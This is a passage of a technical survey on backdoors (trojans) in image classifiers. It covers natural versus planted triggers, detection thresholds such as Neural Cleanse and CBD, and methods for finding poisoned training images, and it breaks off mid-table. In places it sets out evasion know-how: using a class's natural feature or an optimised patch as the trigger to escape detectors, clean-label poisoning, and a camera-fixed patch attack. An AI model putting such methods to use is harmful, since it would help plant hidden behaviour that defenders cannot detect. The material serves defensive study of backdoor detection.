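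On TrojAI rounds two to four and several other sets of models, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of ABS's false positives. It also raised false negatives by up to 30%, because it misclassified some planted triggers as natural. An attacker could exploit this error by using a natural feature of the target class as the trigger, such as a beak for the class "junco". EX-RAY could also misclassify an adversarial patch in a clean model as planted if the patch works through features that have little to do with the target class.

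#### How common and how strong they are

Reese and colleagues took each team's best submission and counted the clean test models that half or more of the teams got wrong. In the second round, there were only 2 among the 72 clean models. In the other image-classification rounds, the counts were 7 of 50, 11 of 144, 6 of 144 and 1 of 108. The 40% figure therefore doesn't mean that the best detectors wrongly flagged 40% of clean models. These counts don't measure how many clean models have a natural trigger that a search could find, and the teams had built filters for false positives by then.

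Some of the frequently misjudged models had received stronger adversarial training than other clean models. In the fourth round, this was the only setting that differed significantly. The result is awkward because adversarial training was supposed to make trojans easier to distinguish from adversarial examples. But Reese and colleagues did not find the pattern in every round, and many models with equally strong adversarial training were not frequently misjudged.

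In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) looked for natural triggers in models that people download and use. They found one in an ordinary VGG16 network that changes about 22×22 pixels of a 224×224 image, or just under 1%. It made the network classify 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as the target class. They concluded that this natural trigger is easier to exploit than a planted trigger covering 4.6% of the image because it is less noticeable.

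That comparison doesn't show that natural triggers are stronger at equal size, because the search for the natural trigger tried to minimise its size, while the poisoner may not have tried to make the planted one small. Planted triggers can be much smaller, such as the single pixel Gu and colleagues used. But the VGG16 patch shows that an unpoisoned model can have a trigger as small as many planted ones and nearly as reliable.

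Tao and colleagues found 315 natural backdoors in 56 downloaded models, with at least one in each model. Existing scanners found at most 65 of them. The count covers language and image models and many kinds of trigger besides patches, so it isn't an estimate of how many models have a small patch trigger. Tao and colleagues attribute the weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's design and training procedure.

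TrojAI's own patch experiments are closer to a fair comparison, because the researchers ran the same search on clean and trojaned models. They used road-sign classifiers from round 11, many of them adversarially trained, and images 256 pixels wide. The search optimised a patch to make the model misclassify images and assign them the same wrong class. They ran it five times per model, each time with a different random start and a randomly chosen source class.

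| Patch | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background, large | 48×48 pixels, 3.5% of the image | Success consistently high |
| Background, medium | 32×32 pixels, 1.6% | Slightly lower, with more variation between models |
| Background, small | 16×16 pixels, 0.4% | Median success usually below 20%, but high for some attacks |
| On the sign, large | 50–75% of the sign | Similar to the large background patch, with more variation |
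| On the sign, medium | 35–50% of the sign | Lower success and more variation |
| On the sign, small | 5–15% of the sign | Higher on average than the small background patch |

The large background patch probably worked because the model treated it as the main sign in the picture. The small patches on the sign are the fairest comparison with the planted polygons because they were similar in size and position. These small patches had unusually high success rates on a group of trojaned models, higher than on any clean model.

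Reese and colleagues examined the small sign patches that worked on more than 80% of images in trojaned models. When the source class had a planted trigger, 73% of the patches led to the same wrong class as that trigger, and most of these patches looked like the trigger. When the source class had no trigger, only 18% led to a planted trigger's target class. After the researchers removed patches that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger, clean and trojaned models gave similar results. The search had therefore found both planted triggers and the same kinds of weakness that clean models have.

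They also replaced the optimised patterns with random noise, a plain black patch or a sign from outside the training set. In the background, noise and black patches had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, a small black patch still worked in some attacks, but the optimised patterns always did best, so they don't work only by hiding part of the sign.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses in these models are less severe than planted triggers, which they designed to work almost every time. They also give an 80% limit for small sign patches, presumably meaning patches unrelated to a planted trigger. As worded, the limit applies to patches that share a class with a planted trigger, but elsewhere they describe such patches exceeding 80%.

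The VGG16 patch exceeds that ceiling, so the ceiling can't be a general rule. The round 11 experiment used random source classes and, in many cases, adversarially trained models, while Tao and colleagues present a single striking example from a different kind of network. Adversarial training may not explain much of the difference, since Tao and colleagues cite studies in which it did little to remove backdoor weaknesses. A cut-off that is safe for one collection of models may cause many false alarms in another.

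### Four borderline cases

#### An optimised patch used as the poison

An attacker can optimise a patch against a clean model and then use it to poison the training data. Reese and colleagues note that researchers have used adversarial perturbations as triggers in this way. Suppose the optimised patch moves 40% of images into the target class before poisoning and 99% afterwards. Poisoning has turned an adversarial patch into a trigger and added 59 percentage points to its success rate, roughly the amount that retraining on clean data would remove.

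This choice of trigger could help the attacker hide the tampering. A defender who tries the patch on unrelated models might find that it sometimes works there too and dismiss it as an ordinary adversarial patch. Comparing success rates is useful because a patch that works almost every time on one model but only sometimes on others still needs explaining.

#### A patch that stays in the camera's view

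*PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) creates backdoor behaviour without changing the model. The attacker puts a printed patch where a fixed camera will always see it, such as on a nearby wall. The model then works more or less normally until a second object, the trigger, enters the camera's view.

The attacker needs to read the model's weights to optimise the patch. One part of the loss penalises the patch for changing predictions on normal images, and the other penalises it for failing to cause the wrong prediction when the trigger is present:

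L(p) = α·L_clean(p) + (1 − α)·L_attack(p).

An α of 0.5 usually works well. At α = 0, the first part disappears and the result is a standard adversarial patch. The attacker doesn't need labelled images, because the model's predictions on the unpatched images can serve as labels.

Across three networks and three datasets, the attack succeeded on 93–99% of images with the trigger. Yuan and colleagues count any misclassification as a success, which is a looser measure than the attack success rate for a chosen class. The fixed patch also reduced clean accuracy by about 10 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where it formed a border 7 pixels wide along the top and left of a 32-pixel image. If the border fills both edges, it covers 39% of the image. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, clean accuracy fell by at most 7 points.

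In a physical test, the researchers put a patch printed on A4 paper below traffic signs and used a model car as the trigger. On images they collected themselves, the classifier got 90.7% of the signs right without the car and misclassified all of them with it.

The trigger here is a plain white square or a model car, so the attacker can choose it as freely as an attacker who poisons the training data. But the model itself contains no trojan, so tests on images without the wall patch will find no backdoor. The model and the wall patch together behave like a trojaned model. A validation set photographed through the installed camera would include the patch, but it would reveal the backdoor only if some of the photographs also contained the trigger.

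#### A cue from honest training data

Reese and colleagues describe a classifier of aerial photographs that learns to associate sports fields with schools because most schools in its training data have them. The classifier might then mistake a military base for a school if the base has a football pitch. The base's owner could exploit this by building one, even though nobody poisoned the data. A cue small enough to be a patch, such as a logo, could work the same way.

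They propose measuring such cues by comparing a model's errors on images of the same class with and without an attribute. If the error rates are p and p′ on n and n′ images, and p* is the error rate over both groups together, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)].

A large score, positive or negative, means chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The method was tested on a classifier of satellite images that was 67% accurate. For military facilities, the classifier's error rate was significantly different on pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00, with a score of −14.3.

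This is evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that the hour itself caused the errors. The calculation assumes that hour, location, cloud cover and other attributes are independent, which is doubtful because satellites pass over different places at different times. The researchers also tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest score. A large score may reflect many images rather than a large effect, so it is weak evidence of how reliably someone could exploit the cue.

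Having the training data doesn't always reveal whether an attacker planted a trigger. Suppose 200 aeroplane photographs in a training set carry the same photo agency's logo. A model might learn to associate the logo with aeroplanes. An attacker could create an identical training set by adding the logo to clean copies of those photographs and leaving their labels unchanged, which would be clean-label poisoning. Training in the same way on either set would produce identical models, so only a record of where the photographs came from, and no test of the data or the model, could distinguish the two cases.

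#### A different patch with the same effect inside the network

A trojaned model may respond to patterns its attacker never planned, which Abad and colleagues call alternative triggers. The researchers averaged the planted trigger's effect on the features, as Karayalçin and colleagues did for vision transformers, and scaled the result to length one to get a direction d. Moving the features of clean images along d raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%.

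They then searched for new changes to each image x that would increase both the target class's probability and the movement along d. The search maximises

J(x) = log Pr(target | x) + β·(features of x)·d,

where β sets the weight of the second term. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded on 92–100% of images when each pixel could change by about an eighth of its range. It also worked after attempts to repair the model. In one case, a repair method cut the planted square's success to 8.9%, but the new search still succeeded on 63.4% of images.

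These alternative triggers change the whole image rather than a patch, and the search produces a new one for each image. The paper leaves finding a single pattern that works on every image to future work. It also doesn't report the same search on clean models. Small changes fitted to each image often mislead ordinary networks, and a standard search without the direction term reached 98.2% on one trojaned model. Success after a repair may therefore partly reflect normal weakness to adversarial examples. Movement along d is better evidence that the images use the backdoor, but the search is designed to produce that movement.

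Harikumar and colleagues' road-sign models are better evidence that poisoning a model once can create several working patches, because the same search failed on clean models.

### Claiming a weakness or claiming tampering

A tester who finds a patch that reliably makes a model predict a particular class can claim that the model has a weakness, but also needs evidence of how the weakness arose to claim that someone tampered with the model.

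| Case | What would support a claim of tampering |
|---|---|
| Optimised patch used as poison | The patch works far better on this model than on honest models for the same task, or the training set contains stamped images with the target label |
| Patch fixed in the camera's view | The patch itself, which is evidence of tampering with the scene but not with the model |
| Cue from honest data | Records showing that someone added the cue deliberately |
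| Different patch with the same effect inside the network | The same search fails on comparable clean models, or the tester already knows the planted trigger |

When deciding whether to use a model, it may be enough to know that it has a weakness, without knowing whether someone planted it. Tao and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit natural and planted backdoors equally well. A system that checks incoming images also doesn't need to know where a patch came from, and one such detector, SentiNet, looks for both trojan triggers and adversarial patches.

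Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters more when deciding what to do about the model or its supplier. Liu and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't be blamed for natural triggers that arise because classes are similar, and that users may reasonably keep such a model if they know its limits. They also found planted backdoors easier to repair than natural ones. If two kinds of bird differ mainly in their beaks, a repair that makes the model ignore beaks will make it worse at telling the birds apart. A planted yellow square doesn't help the model tell classes apart, so the model can learn to ignore it with little loss of accuracy.

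## What a detection threshold is and how it is set

A threshold test for trojans compares a detection statistic with a threshold that clean items seldom cross. The statistic might be the size of the smallest patch that makes a model assign most images to a given class. High values are suspicious for some statistics and low values for others, but changing the statistic's sign turns one case into the other.

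If high scores are suspicious, a test flags every item that scores above a threshold τ. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that score above τ, so a defender who will accept 5% false positives sets τ at the 95th percentile of clean items' scores. This calculation uses only clean items. The true positive rate depends on how triggered inputs or trojaned models score, which the defender usually can't know in advance.

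The defender doesn't know F exactly either and has to estimate it. They can use clean validation images, the other classes of the same model, or clean models they train for comparison.

### A quantile of clean scores

The simplest method is to score some clean validation images and use a quantile of the scores as the cut-off. With 1,000 images and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the cut-off is the 950th lowest score, which leaves 50 images above it. STRIP uses a quantile this way. It blends an incoming image with clean ones and flags the image if the predictions vary too little.

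This method assumes that the clean images the classifier receives in use resemble the validation images. If the validation photographs show road signs by day but the camera also works at night, clean night photographs may score higher and cause far more than 5% false alarms. The validation images must also be free of triggers. If 200 of the 1,000 carried the trigger and scored higher than all the others, the 5% cut-off would flag only the top 50 of them, and the test would miss about 75% of later triggered images.

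Even with the right kind of images, a sample gives only an estimate. A nominal 5% false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 images and 2.2 points with 100. Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, add a safety margin for this error. To keep the false positive rate at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ, they choose the cut-off τ so that

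F̂(τ) = 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where F̂ is the share of the n validation scores at or below τ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043. A 5% limit then puts the cut-off at the 99.3rd percentile, and only about 7 of the 1,000 validation images score above it. The guarantee doesn't cover limits below 4.3%, for which the method uses the highest validation score. A guaranteed limit of 1% would take more than 18,000 images.

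The margin is large because the inequality behind it covers every possible cut-off at once. A guarantee for one particular cut-off needs fewer images. If the defender uses the highest of 299 clean scores as the cut-off, the false positive rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. For any cut-off with a higher rate, all 299 clean images would score below it less than 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495). However, such a high cut-off may miss more triggers.

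### An outlier rule across a model's own classes

A defender with one suspicious model may have no clean models to compare it with, but a ten-class model provides ten values of the same statistic. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for a small patch that sends images to each class, then look for a class whose patch is unusually small. Suppose the ten patches have these sizes in pixels:

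62, 70, 58, 66, 74, 61, 68, 65, 71, 12.

The median is 65.5. The distances from it, in the same order, are 3.5, 4.5, 7.5, 0.5, 8.5, 4.5, 2.5, 0.5, 5.5 and 53.5. The median of these distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 6.67, which estimates the standard deviation if the clean sizes follow a normal distribution. The last class therefore has an anomaly index of 53.5 / 6.67, or about 8, well above the usual cut-off of 2. The next smallest patch, at 58 pixels, has an index of 1.1.

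The mean and standard deviation would work less well because the outlier affects both. Here they are 60.7 and 17.8, which puts the 12-pixel patch only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. In a set of ten values, none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

The outlier rule assumes that most classes are clean and that their patches have similar sizes. If an attacker makes all ten classes targets, all ten patches may be small and none will stand out. If six are targets with patches of about 12 pixels, the median will also be about 12, and the four clean classes will look like outliers on the large side.

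The example output included with the *Neural Cleanse* code comes from a trojaned classifier of German road signs. The median patch size is 64.5, the deviation is 13.2, and one class has a patch of size 16.1 and an index of 3.65. Dividing that patch's distance from the median by 13.2 already gives about 3.65, so the printed deviation presumably includes the factor 1.4826. Applying the factor again would give an index of about 2.5.

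### The cost of testing many classes

Each additional class gives a clean model another chance to cross the cut-off. If clean scores were normal and independent, a one-sided cut-off of 2 would flag a given class 2.3% of the time. The chance of flagging at least one of K classes is

1 − (1 − 0.0228)ᴷ,

which is about 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43. To keep the rate for the whole model at 5%, the cut-off would have to rise to about 2.57 for ten classes and 3.04 for 43. These figures treat the median and spread as known. Estimating them from only ten values would tend to add more false alarms.

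*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) measured how often Neural Cleanse flags clean models. It flagged 20% of those for CIFAR-10, close to the calculated 21%, but 40% for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits that also has ten classes. For GTSRB, a dataset of German road signs with 43 classes, it flagged 20%, far below the calculated 63%. The formula explains why having many classes can lead to more false positives, but it doesn't predict the false positive rate for a given dataset, because real patch sizes are neither normally distributed nor independent.

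A detector can build the correction into its test. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) look for the smallest change that moves images from one class to another, for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of classes. They score each change by the reciprocal of its size, so a suspiciously small change scores high. They assume at most one target class, which can affect at most K − 1 pairs, so they set aside the K − 1 highest scores. They then fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive values, to the rest, adjusting the fit for the scores they left out.

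If G is the fitted distribution and r the highest score of all, the probability that a clean model would have a highest score at least that large is

p = 1 − G(r)^(K(K−1)).

The researchers flag the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes there are 90 pairs, so flagging the model requires a score that a single clean pair would exceed less than 0.06% of the time. The 5% false positive rate therefore depends on the accuracy of the Gamma curve far into its tail, but the curve was fitted to only 81 scores. The formula also treats the pairs as independent. Some clean pairs have high scores because the model already confuses the two classes, so the researchers estimate how large a change would cause that initial confusion and add that amount to the measured size.

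### Ranking a score among clean ones

Conformal calibration replaces the assumed curve with a ranking. The defender collects n clean scores and counts how many are at least as high as the new one. The usual p-value is

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 clean calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 4/100, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm. The method assumes that a new clean item is exchangeable with the calibration items, which means that every order of their scores is equally likely. A new clean item therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest among the 100. The scores do not need to follow a normal distribution.

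The 5% false-positive rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for a particular set can be higher. A test at the 5% level needs at least 19 clean scores, because with fewer, even the highest rank gives a p-value above 0.05. For images, this rank-based method is almost the same as the quantile method, with a small correction for sample size. Calibration is harder for whole models, because the defender needs clean models comparable to the one being inspected.

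### CBD, a certified detector

CBD tests a whole model by conformal calibration and is guaranteed to detect an attack when a certain mathematical condition holds. The defender has the model and a small clean dataset, which contained 5,000 to 10,000 images in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. The method assumes a single trigger and a single target class.

The statistic is the "local dominant probability". For each of the K classes, the defender picks one image that the model assigns to that class, makes 1,024 copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and records the share of copies the model assigns to each class. The defender then averages each class's share over the K starting images and takes the largest average as the statistic.

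In an invented example with four classes, noise never changes the label in a clean model, so each class gets an average share of 25% and the statistic is 0.25, its lowest possible value. In a trojaned model, noise moves 40% of the copies from each of the other three classes into the target class, while copies from the target class stay there. The target's average share is (0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1) / 4 = 0.55, which is the statistic.

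Noise can have this effect when the trigger changes the image only slightly, because the stamped image is then close to the original. The model assigns many noisy versions of the stamped image to the target class, so it also assigns some noisy copies of the original to that class, even though none contains the exact trigger.

#### Shadow models and false positives

To learn which values are normal, the defender trains N clean "shadow" models with the same design as the suspicious one and computes the statistic for each. Xiang and colleagues used 100, or 50 for TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Each model took under a minute to train for the smaller datasets and 41 minutes for TinyImageNet.

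Shadow models are trained on less data than a normal model, and some have unusually high scores. The defender can discard the m highest scores to keep them from making the cut-off too strict. With 100 shadow models and a 5% significance level, CBD flags a model that scores higher than at least 95 of them if the defender discards none, or at least 76 if the defender discards 20.

Discarding scores weakens the false positive guarantee. With many shadow models, the proven bound on the false positive rate is α + (1 − α)m/N. If α is 5%, the bound rises to 24% when m is a fifth of N. The bound assumes that clean models under inspection tend to score no higher than the shadow models. Xiang and colleagues found this on all four of their datasets and attribute it to the shadow models' smaller training sets.

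#### The guarantee and the measured rates

Let S be the cut-off and Δ the trigger's L2 size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If Δ varies between the starting images, use the largest. Let π be the trigger's resistance to noise, measured as the share of noisy stamped copies that the model assigns to the target class, for the starting image where this share is lowest. CBD is certain to detect the attack if

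Δ < σ[Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(S)],

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 1, S = 0.5 and π = 0.99, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 2.33. If π falls to 0.9, it covers them only up to 1.28.

The condition depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. It describes the attacks that CBD would detect, so the absence of an alarm doesn't certify a model as clean.

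For the main experiment, Xiang and colleagues created 50 attacks per dataset with faint patterns spread over many pixels. They kept only attacks with at least 90% success and at most a 2% loss of clean accuracy. The certified rate is the share of attacks that meet the condition, and the measured rate is the share that CBD detected.

| Dataset | Certified, size up to 0.75 | Measured, size up to 0.75 | Clean models flagged | Certified, size 0.75–1.5 | Measured, size 0.75–1.5 |
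|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 98% | 100% | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| SVHN | 84% | 100% | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% | 28% | 84% |

These are the best results across several noise levels and numbers of discarded scores, so a defender who had to choose the settings in advance might do worse.

#### A high-contrast patch

A 4×4 colour patch has 16 pixels and 48 colour values. If the patch turns black pixels white on a scale from 0 to 1, each value changes by 1 and the L2 size of the change is √48, or about 6.9. That is more than nine times the 0.75 limit in the main experiment. The guarantee has no fixed limit, though, so the patch still has to be checked against the formula.

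Xiang and colleagues also give a practical way to choose σ from the shadow models, which produced 1.14 for CIFAR-10. The lowest possible cut-off with ten classes is 0.1, and the highest π below 1 that 1,024 copies can give is 1,023/1,024. Even with both favourable values, the guarantee covers sizes only up to 1.14 × (3.10 + 1.28), or about 5.0. The same calculation gives 5.9 for GTSRB and 1.7 for SVHN. The black-to-white patch exceeds the limit in all three cases.

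The published procedure makes an exception when the model assigns all 1,024 noisy copies of every stamped image to the target class. It then sets π to exactly 1, and the formula certifies a trigger of any size. This guarantee isn't sound, because 1,024 successes in a row show only that the true share is above about 99.7%, with 95% confidence. Setting π to that value instead would lower the CIFAR-10 limit to 4.6. Stronger noise would raise the limit, but it also raises the scores of clean models.

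The formula is more favourable to a faint patch. If the same 4×4 patch changed each value by only 0.1, its size would be 0.69, within the range of the main experiment.

CBD can still detect patches that its guarantee doesn't cover. Xiang and colleagues tested it on 20 trojaned models per dataset with small noisy patches at random positions:

| Dataset and patch | Shadow scores discarded (of 100) | Certified | Measured | Clean models flagged |
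|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 2×2 | 0 | 5% | 75% | 0% |
| GTSRB, 2×2 | 20 | 15% | 90% | 0% |
| SVHN, 3×3 | 0 | 45% | 75% | 0% |
| SVHN, 3×3 | 20 | 65% | 95% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 0 | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 20 | 25% | 75% | 25% |

The CBD paper attributes the low certified rates to the size of the triggers. For patches like these, the evidence for CBD is mainly its measured detection rates. On CIFAR-10, discarding scores improved the measured rate, but with false alarms on a quarter of clean models.

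### The most powerful rule at a fixed false positive rate

Once the defender has fixed the false positive rate, the best rule is the one with the highest true positive rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics gives this rule when the defender knows how likely each input is among clean images and among triggered ones. The rule flags an input if the ratio of its probability among triggered images to its probability among clean ones is above a cut-off.

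Suppose inputs come in three kinds. Kind A makes up 1% of clean inputs and 50% of triggered ones, kind B makes up 4% and 40%, and kind C makes up 95% and 10%. The ratios of triggered share to clean share are 50, 10 and about 0.1. With a 5% limit on false positives, the defender should flag A and B, which catches 90% of triggered inputs. Flagging some of C in place of A or B would catch fewer triggered inputs at the same false positive rate.

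The defender normally doesn't know the distribution of triggered inputs, but Xian and colleagues show how to work it out from the model in a simplified case. In this case, clean inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, which describes how the input values vary together. The classifier is linear, with weights θ, and outputs the target class when θᵀx > 0. The trigger adds a fixed vector γ of known length c to every input.

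The attack then succeeds with probability Φ(γᵀθ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where Φ is the normal distribution function. This is highest when γ points in the same direction as θ, so there is exactly one best trigger, γ* = cθ/‖θ‖. A defender who can read the weights can therefore calculate the trigger of an attacker who made the best choice. The most powerful score for an input z is proportional to

exp[zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ*)].

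The two terms are the squared distances of z from the average clean input and from the average triggered input, measured relative to the variation among clean inputs. Expanding them cancels the terms quadratic in z, so the ranking depends only on γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹z, which measures how far the input lies along one direction.

Even this rule performs badly when the trigger is small relative to normal variation. At a 5% false positive rate, its true positive rate is Φ(d − 1.645), where d = √(γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹γ*) is the trigger's size relative to that variation. This gives 91% for d = 3 but 26% for d = 1.

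Real image classifiers don't meet these conditions. They aren't linear, and a patch replaces pixels, so the change it makes depends on the pixels it covers. An attacker may choose a convenient sticker over the mathematically best trigger. A deep network can also have more than one best trigger. Harikumar and colleagues found many equally effective patches in their trojaned road-sign models.

#### The practical version

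For real networks, Xian and colleagues use a score that needs no knowledge of the trigger. They take the image's features h and compute

(h − μ)ᵀM⁻¹(h − μ),

where μ is the average of the clean validation features and M describes their variation. An image scores high if its features are far from the average in a direction where clean images vary little. The score no longer compares clean with triggered inputs, so it isn't the most powerful rule and can also flag clean images that are merely unusual.

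To make M stable, they mix the measured covariance matrix C with a matrix that treats all D features alike:

M = (1 − β)C + β(tr(C)/D)I.

Here tr(C) is the sum of the features' variances, I is the identity matrix, and β, usually one half for images, sets the mixture. Without this step, the calculation would have been impossible for one of their networks, because 1,000 images can't give an invertible covariance matrix for its 4,096 features.

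The guarantee on false positives holds only if validation scores behave like the scores of new clean images. Images used to determine μ and M tend to score lower than new ones, which would make the cut-off too low. Xian and colleagues reduced this problem by splitting the validation set and choosing a β for which the two parts' scores passed a test of similarity. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the average false positive rates agreed with the theoretical limits.

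For an ordinary patch trigger, the area under the ROC curve was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on GTSRB. For Adaptive Patch, an attack designed to make triggered images hard to separate by their features, it was 0.98 and 0.87. (Xian and colleagues call their framework Conformal Backdoor Detection and also shorten it to CBD, but it is a different method from the certified detector.)

### Why a good ROC curve doesn't supply a cut-off

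The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the scores rank, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged but makes the old cut-off useless. Scores can shift similarly between models. Suppose clean images score 0.1–0.3 and triggered ones 0.5–0.7 on one model, while on another they score 0.6–0.8 and 0.9–1.0. The area is 1 for both, but a cut-off of 0.4, which works for the first model, would flag every clean image on the second.

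The area under the ROC curve also does not give the detection rate at a particular cut-off. If clean and triggered scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an area of 0.87 would catch only about 48% of triggers at a 5% false positive rate.

A researcher who knows which items are trojaned can choose a good point on the curve. Xiang and colleagues did this for two rival detectors that have no automatic cut-off. For each dataset, they chose the cut-off that caught the most trojaned models while flagging 5% of clean ones, an advantage they call unrealistic. CBD's statistic caught 89.4% of trojaned models on average with a cut-off chosen this way. Changing only the cut-off, to one set from the shadow models with no discarded scores, lowered this to 77.2%. No clean models were flagged at that cut-off.

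### Thresholds and base rates

The right cut-off also depends on how common trojans are. If 10 of 1,000 models are trojaned, a detector with a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate raises 9 correct alarms and about 50 wrong ones. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

The result is still useful for deciding which models to examine further. Only one trojaned model remains among the roughly 940 that pass, and the defender can run a second test on the 59 or so that fail. If that test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 8 trojaned models and 2 or 3 clean ones would fail both. But two detectors that search for small patches would probably find the same natural triggers, so the second would remove fewer false alarms than calculated here.

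## Finding poisoned images in a batch of training data

Batch-level tests search the training data for stamped images one class at a time. The defender runs every training image with a given label through the trained network and checks whether the features form one group or two.

### Two routes to the same label

In the earlier example of stamped dogs labelled "aeroplane", the trained network recognises real aeroplanes by their wings and fuselage, and the stamped dogs by the patch. The output layer must map both groups' features to "aeroplane", but those features can differ in other ways. The tests rely on the two groups differing from each other more than real aeroplanes differ among themselves.

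Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found evidence that a network can learn to link the patch to the target class separately from the features of real signs. They stamped the patch on 200 road signs from a single class, relabelled them as the target class and added them to the GTSRB training set. The trained network assigned 54.6% of patched signs from across all the classes to the target class, although it had seen the patch on only one class in training. When they put the patch on random pictures that belonged to none of the classes, the network assigned 98.7% of them to the target class. The patch alone was therefore nearly always enough, but the features of a real sign could outweigh it.

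### Activation Clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses the premise in a test that needs no trusted images. (This is a different Chen from the author of the sunglasses attack.) The defender trains the network on the suspicious data, records each image's activations in the last hidden layer and sorts them by class. Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data, reduces the activations to ten numbers per image. The 2-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one and moves each centre to the average of its images, repeating the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

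Because 2-means returns two clusters even for an unpoisoned class, the defender still has to decide whether the split is suspicious. If the attacker can have poisoned at most 20% of a class, one rule is to treat any cluster with less than 20% of the images as suspicious. In the experiments, unpoisoned classes split between 50/50 and 70/30, while classes with 15% poison split 85/15. But a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 71/29, and the unpoisoned class for the digit 4 split 70/30, so no size rule could distinguish those two.

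The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For image i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b(i) its average distance to the images in the other cluster. Its score is

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)),

and the class's score is the average over all its images. An image at an average distance of 2 from its own cluster and 8 from the other scores 0.75. Chen and colleagues suggest flagging a class above a cut-off somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15, if there are no clean data to set a better one. These are low scores. At 0.10, an image is only 10% closer to its own cluster than to the other.

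The choice of cut-off within that range matters. The paper gives scores for nine image classes, each in a poisoned and a clean version. A cut-off of 0.15 catches six of the nine poisoned classes and flags no clean ones. A cut-off of 0.10 catches eight but also flags three clean ones.

A slower rule worked better, but it requires retraining the network for each suspicious cluster. The defender removes the cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data, and uses it to classify the removed images. Clean images mostly get their original label back, while stamped images mostly get the label of their source class. The score is the number of removed images that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label, and the default cut-off is 1. Every poisoned image class scored 0.13 or less, and every clean class scored at least 3.5.

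In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues poisoned all ten MNIST classes by adding stamped images of each digit labeled as the next digit up. With 10% poison, clustering separated stamped from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. On American road signs, clustering was 100% accurate with 15% and 33% poison. The researchers couldn't plant a working trojan in the road-sign network with 10% poison or less, so the road-sign result doesn't cover those amounts.

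2-means struggles when only a few images are poisoned because it minimises the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. Splitting a large group of clean images down the middle can reduce that total more than separating a few stamped images from it. If clean features are normally distributed, a rough calculation shows that the stamped images must be about 3.6 standard deviations away from the clean ones for 2-means to separate them when 5% of the images are poisoned, and about 8 when 1% are. Guo and colleagues also name small poisoning rates as the method's main weakness.

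### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give every image a score instead of splitting the class. Let hᵢ be the features of image i, h̄ their average over the class, and v the top singular vector of the centred features, which is the direction in which the class varies most. The spectral score is

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄)·v)²,

the squared distance of the image from the class average along that direction. The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes 1.5 times that many from each class, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest. The cut-off is therefore a fixed share of each class rather than a particular score.

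A group of stamped images increases the variance in its own direction. If a share ε of the class carries the trigger and the average features of the two groups are a distance d apart, the stamped images add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the averages. When this is large enough, v points roughly along that line. Tran and colleagues prove that the score separates the groups, with at most a share ε of each on the wrong side, if

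d² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, the distance has to be about 11 times σ, and at 1% about 24 times. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test can work at shorter distances.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Their triggers were a single pixel, an X or an L, in random colours and positions. They added 250 or 500 stamped images to the target class, which they call 5% and 10% poison. In the main results, removal left at most 57 of the 250 stamped images and at most 7 of the 500. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained only on clean data. This held even in the run with 57 left, presumably because so few images couldn't plant the trojan again.

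#### An example in two dimensions

Take an invented class of 100 images with two features each. Ten images sit at each position:

| Position | Honest images | Stamped images | Spectral score |
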